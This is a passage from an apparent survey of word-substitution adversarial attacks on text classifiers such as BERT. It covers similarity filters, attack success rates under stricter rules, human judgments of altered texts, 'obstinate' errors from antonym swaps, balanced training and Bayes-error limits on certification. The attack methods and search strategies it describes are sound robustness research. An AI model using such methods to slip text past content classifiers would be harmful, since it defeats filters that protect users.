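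Whether a weaker word changes the correct label depends on the classes. If "the ending works beautifully" becomes "the ending works acceptably", the eight-word review probably still counts as favourable, but a classifier that predicts star ratings might be right to give it one star fewer. The correct label can even change when the meaning doesn't. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label.

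Most misspellings keep a sentence's meaning because readers can correct them. But changing one letter can turn "not" into "now", which reverses the meaning of "the film is not good".

Nonsensical neighbours are harder to deal with, because a text such as "Gargantuan character interaction" (changed from "Great character interaction") may have no correct label. A tester can exclude such texts or keep the old label, and the choice affects every measurement.

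### Automatic checks

Attacks use automatic filters meant to remove bad substitutions. Similarity in these filters is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

| Check | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | Similar vectors for the old and new word | A synonym of the wrong sense |
| Part of speech | The same grammatical role | Antonyms |
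| Sentence similarity | Similar vectors for the whole text before and after | One reversed word in a long text |
| Fluency | A high enough probability under a language model | Fluent text with the opposite meaning |

*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) acknowledges that the substitutes it takes from a language model are sometimes antonyms or irrelevant words.

The implementation also affects how far a neighbour can drift from the original text. Jin and colleagues required a sentence similarity of about 0.88, but their program compared each new version with the previous one, not with the original. A similarity of 0.88 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees, so three such steps in the same direction would add up to 86 degrees, or a similarity of 0.07 to the original.

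In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) corrected this and then tightened the thresholds. The table shows the attack's percentage success rate against BERT.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Previous version | 85.0 | 90.5 |
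| 0.5 | 0.88 | Original | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.5 | 42.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.6 | 25.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.5 | 11.1 |

Morris and colleagues set the thresholds using human ratings of whether the changes preserved the meaning, where 4 meant "agree" and 5 "strongly agree". Changes made by Jin and colleagues' attack scored 3.28 on average. To reach about 4, Morris and colleagues had to set the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98. They also added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT on five datasets then fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

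The word threshold accounted for most of the fall. Removing it raised success on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the sentence check raised it to 22.9% and removing the grammar checker to 5.8%. Hauser and colleagues object that these thresholds also exclude many substitutions that people accept, so the lowest success rates probably understate BERT's vulnerability.

Classifiers still make some errors on neighbours that meet even the strict rules. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" became "films".

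Stricter rules also change the number of queries. Morris and colleagues ran two searches against the same BERT classifier of short film reviews under the original rules and the strict ones.

| Rules | Search | Success (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Word ranking | 91.1 | 77 |
| Original | Genetic | 95.0 | 3,226 |
| Strict | Word ranking | 10.6 | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0 | 4,432 |

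Word ranking used fewer queries on average under the strict rules, probably because fewer substitutes were left to try. But if the averages include failed attacks, the number of queries per adversarial example rose from about 85 to 256 for word ranking and from about 3,400 to 36,900 for the genetic search. The classifier was the same throughout, so the rules alone caused this three- to elevenfold increase.

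### What readers make of the altered texts

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced a genetic attack and reported that people classified its altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues argue that people should not be asked about similarity, because two texts that differ in a few words can seem similar even when their meanings differ. When they asked people whether the altered texts kept the original meaning, the same attack scored only 2.70 out of 5.

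Hauser and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 100 individual word swaps from each of four attacks, with the changed word highlighted in its context. Only 24% of the swaps made by Jin and colleagues' attack scored above 5 out of 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning was preserved. Only 3% of BAE's swaps did, even though BAE requires a sentence similarity of 0.936.

Most adversarial examples contain several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues count an example as valid only if every swap is acceptable. If swaps are independent and 24% of them are acceptable, a text with three swaps is valid only 1.4% of the time. Allowing for the actual numbers of swaps, they estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning. They consider this estimate generous to the attacks, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. However, acceptable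 swaps may cluster in the same texts, which would make the valid share larger.

In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 film and service reviews of up to 50 words. The reviews included both originals and texts altered by nine attacks on DistilBERT. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones.

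| Attack | Original label (%) |
|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 85.9 |
| WordNet synonyms | 74.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5 |
| BAE | 55.4 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8 |

The difference between Jin and colleagues' adversarial examples and unaltered texts was not statistically significant. Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of that attack's examples preserve the meaning, but the two findings are compatible because a swap can damage a review's meaning while leaving it clearly favourable. A robustness region concerns the label, so most of this attack's examples still appear to be real classifier errors. BAE's examples are much weaker evidence of such errors, since guessing between two classes would be right 50% of the time.

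The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether participants chose the original label, so limiting the number of changes doesn't ensure that the original label still applies. It does make tampering less noticeable, because participants grew more suspicious as the number of changes rose. They thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts and 21.4% of the originals.

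People can also find valid substitutions with few queries. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), successful examples written by people took 10.9 queries on average, while some automated attacks made thousands. That average leaves out failed attempts, but it suggests that programs need many queries under strict rules partly because of how they search.

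### Checks by language models

More recent tests use language models to produce the rewordings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses five model-written paraphrases of each benchmark question. The model was told to preserve the meaning and avoid negations, and the researchers then validated the results. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) allows only synonyms and changes of sentence structure that leave a text true in exactly the same circumstances. This is stricter than requiring similar vectors, but it may not be enough for reviews, because changing "slim" to "scrawny" can leave a description true but no longer complimentary.

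Newer models still fail on some of these rewordings. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some answers changed from wrong to right, so more answers changed than the fall in accuracy indicates. Nobody chose these paraphrases to mislead the models, so an attacker could probably lower accuracy further.

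A language model can also judge whether the old label still fits. GPT-4o's judgements of the texts that Guo and colleagues altered were close to those of their volunteers. But a judge that makes the same mistake as the classifier will reject a genuine adversarial example. Lan and colleagues' stricter count required two other models to recover the right answer, so it may have left out some real errors.

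### Keeping the label when the meaning has changed

A classifier can also be too stable. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call ordinary adversarial examples "fickle", because the classifier's label changes when it shouldn't. They call an example "obstinate" when the correct label changes but the classifier's doesn't. For instance, BERT was 92.2% confident that two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems were duplicates. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" in one of them raised its confidence to 97.6%, although the questions were no longer duplicates.

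Chen and colleagues tested whether protecting BERT against synonym swaps made it more likely to keep its label when a change in meaning should alter it. Their antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the label stayed the same. The table shows success rates in per cent on two tasks: classifying whether one sentence follows from another, and whether two questions are duplicates.

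| Training | Sentences: synonyms | Sentences: antonyms | Questions: synonyms | Questions: antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| Adversarial | 21.7 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

SAFER training protected best against synonym attacks but made BERT more vulnerable to antonym attacks on both tasks. Adversarial training did not make BERT more vulnerable to antonyms, and it raised the success rate of antonym attacks on RoBERTa by only one to two points, so the harm seems to depend on the training method. SAFER's synonym lists may have contributed. They came from a standard embedding, where antonyms can be close together, so some of the training examples may have trained BERT to ignore a reversal of meaning.

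Balanced training uses both kinds of example. If d is the distance between two texts in the network's internal representation, it adds the penalty

max(0, m + d(original, synonym version) − d(original, antonym version)),

which is zero once the antonym version is further away than the synonym version by at least m. This reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training, but it protected less well against synonyms than SAFER or adversarial training did. The experiments cover only pairs of sentences, and they assume that an antonym changes the correct label, which is usually but not always true.

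Obstinate errors can be easy to find. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, asked BERT questions about a passage, then changed words in the questions so that the passage no longer answered them. BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" when asked what Fort Caroline became after a Spanish attack. It gave the same answer, with slightly more confidence, when "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline". Word swaps succeeded on more than 60% of questions with at most 160 model runs per question, and on 95% with more runs.

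These attacks can also be invalid. Welbl and colleagues inspected a sample of successful attacks and found that only 51% of the word swaps and 84% of the name swaps had produced a sensible question that needed a different answer. Training on altered questions substantially reduced the errors without lowering accuracy on unaltered ones.

Larger models can also be obstinate. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six leading models on altered versions of 50 programming problems. With 90% of the problem description removed, the models still passed the original tests in 85% of cases. They also often ignored edits that changed the task. They may have recognised well-known problems from their training data, so the result doesn't apply directly to classifiers.

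A certificate that covers replacement by any word proves that the label stays the same when "good" becomes "bad", so it guarantees obstinate errors, where the label should change but doesn't.

### When the classes overlap

Better lists would not make every text certifiable, because some texts have no certain label. If half of all readers would call a mixed review favourable, no classifier can agree with more than half of them. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a task:

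Bayes error = the average over all texts of (1 − the probability of the most likely class).

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that this also limits certified accuracy:

1. A robust classifier has to give an input's label to its whole neighbourhood.
2. In effect, this spreads each input's label evenly over the inputs around it.
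3. Where neighbourhoods from different classes overlap, the labels conflict. Zhang and Sun prove that spreading the labels can raise the Bayes error but never lower it.
4. Inputs too close to such a conflict cannot be certified, whichever classifier is used.

For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the calculated limit is 67.49%, while the best certified training had reached 62.84% by 2023. The limit relies on estimated probabilities, and the formula can set it too low. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with one class at 0 and below, the other at 2.5 and above, and permitted changes of up to 1. A boundary at 1.25 certifies every input, but the formula still gives a limit below 100% because it tests robustness on inputs already spread towards the other class.

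Zhang and Sun tested only images and artificial data, but the central idea also applies to text. If two texts with different correct labels share a neighbour, at most one of them can have a valid certificate, because the classifier gives that neighbour only one label. For example, "The ending works nicely" and "The ending works poorly" would conflict if "acceptably" were a permitted substitute for both "nicely" and "poorly".

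How often two texts with different labels share a neighbour depends on the permitted changes. Two long reviews rarely share one when each word has only a few synonyms. But if any word may change, a spam message and a legitimate one of up to 50 words each always have a text within 25 edits of both, so no classifier can certify both labels against 25 edits.

Labels in text collections are also uncertain. The participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study disagreed with 11.2% of the labels on unaltered reviews. Some of this disagreement is probably carelessness, since classifiers often do better. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the Bayes error, and the limit for text classifiers remains unknown.

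### What a fixed list can still compare

One reply to the objection is that a flawed list is equally flawed for everyone who uses it. This works fairly well for comparing searches, which is why Yoo and colleagues kept the substitutes and filters the same. Jin and colleagues had reported that their attack succeeded more often than the earlier genetic attack, but theirs used looser rules. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same rules, the genetic search succeeded more often, under both the original rules and the strict ones.

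The ranking of complete attacks is less stable, because each attack uses its own source of substitutes. When Hauser and colleagues tested each attack under its own rules, BERT-Attack succeeded on 93.5% of Yelp reviews and Jin and colleagues' attack on 90.5%. When every substitute had to have a word similarity of at least 0.5, BERT-Attack's success rate fell to 49.5%. The rate for Jin and colleagues' attack stayed at 90.5%, because it already had this rule.

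The reply fails when classifiers are being compared and the list contains changes that ought to alter the label, because a classifier that correctly changes its label then scores worse than one that doesn't. Testing the classifiers on a second list, made up of changes that should alter the label, would expose this, as the antonym attack did for SAFER.

A fixed list also cannot show that a particular radius is correct. A person can check an upper bound by reading the one adversarial example and deciding whether its original label still fits. But a lower bound may cover 10^31 rewordings, too many for anyone to check that they all deserve the same label.
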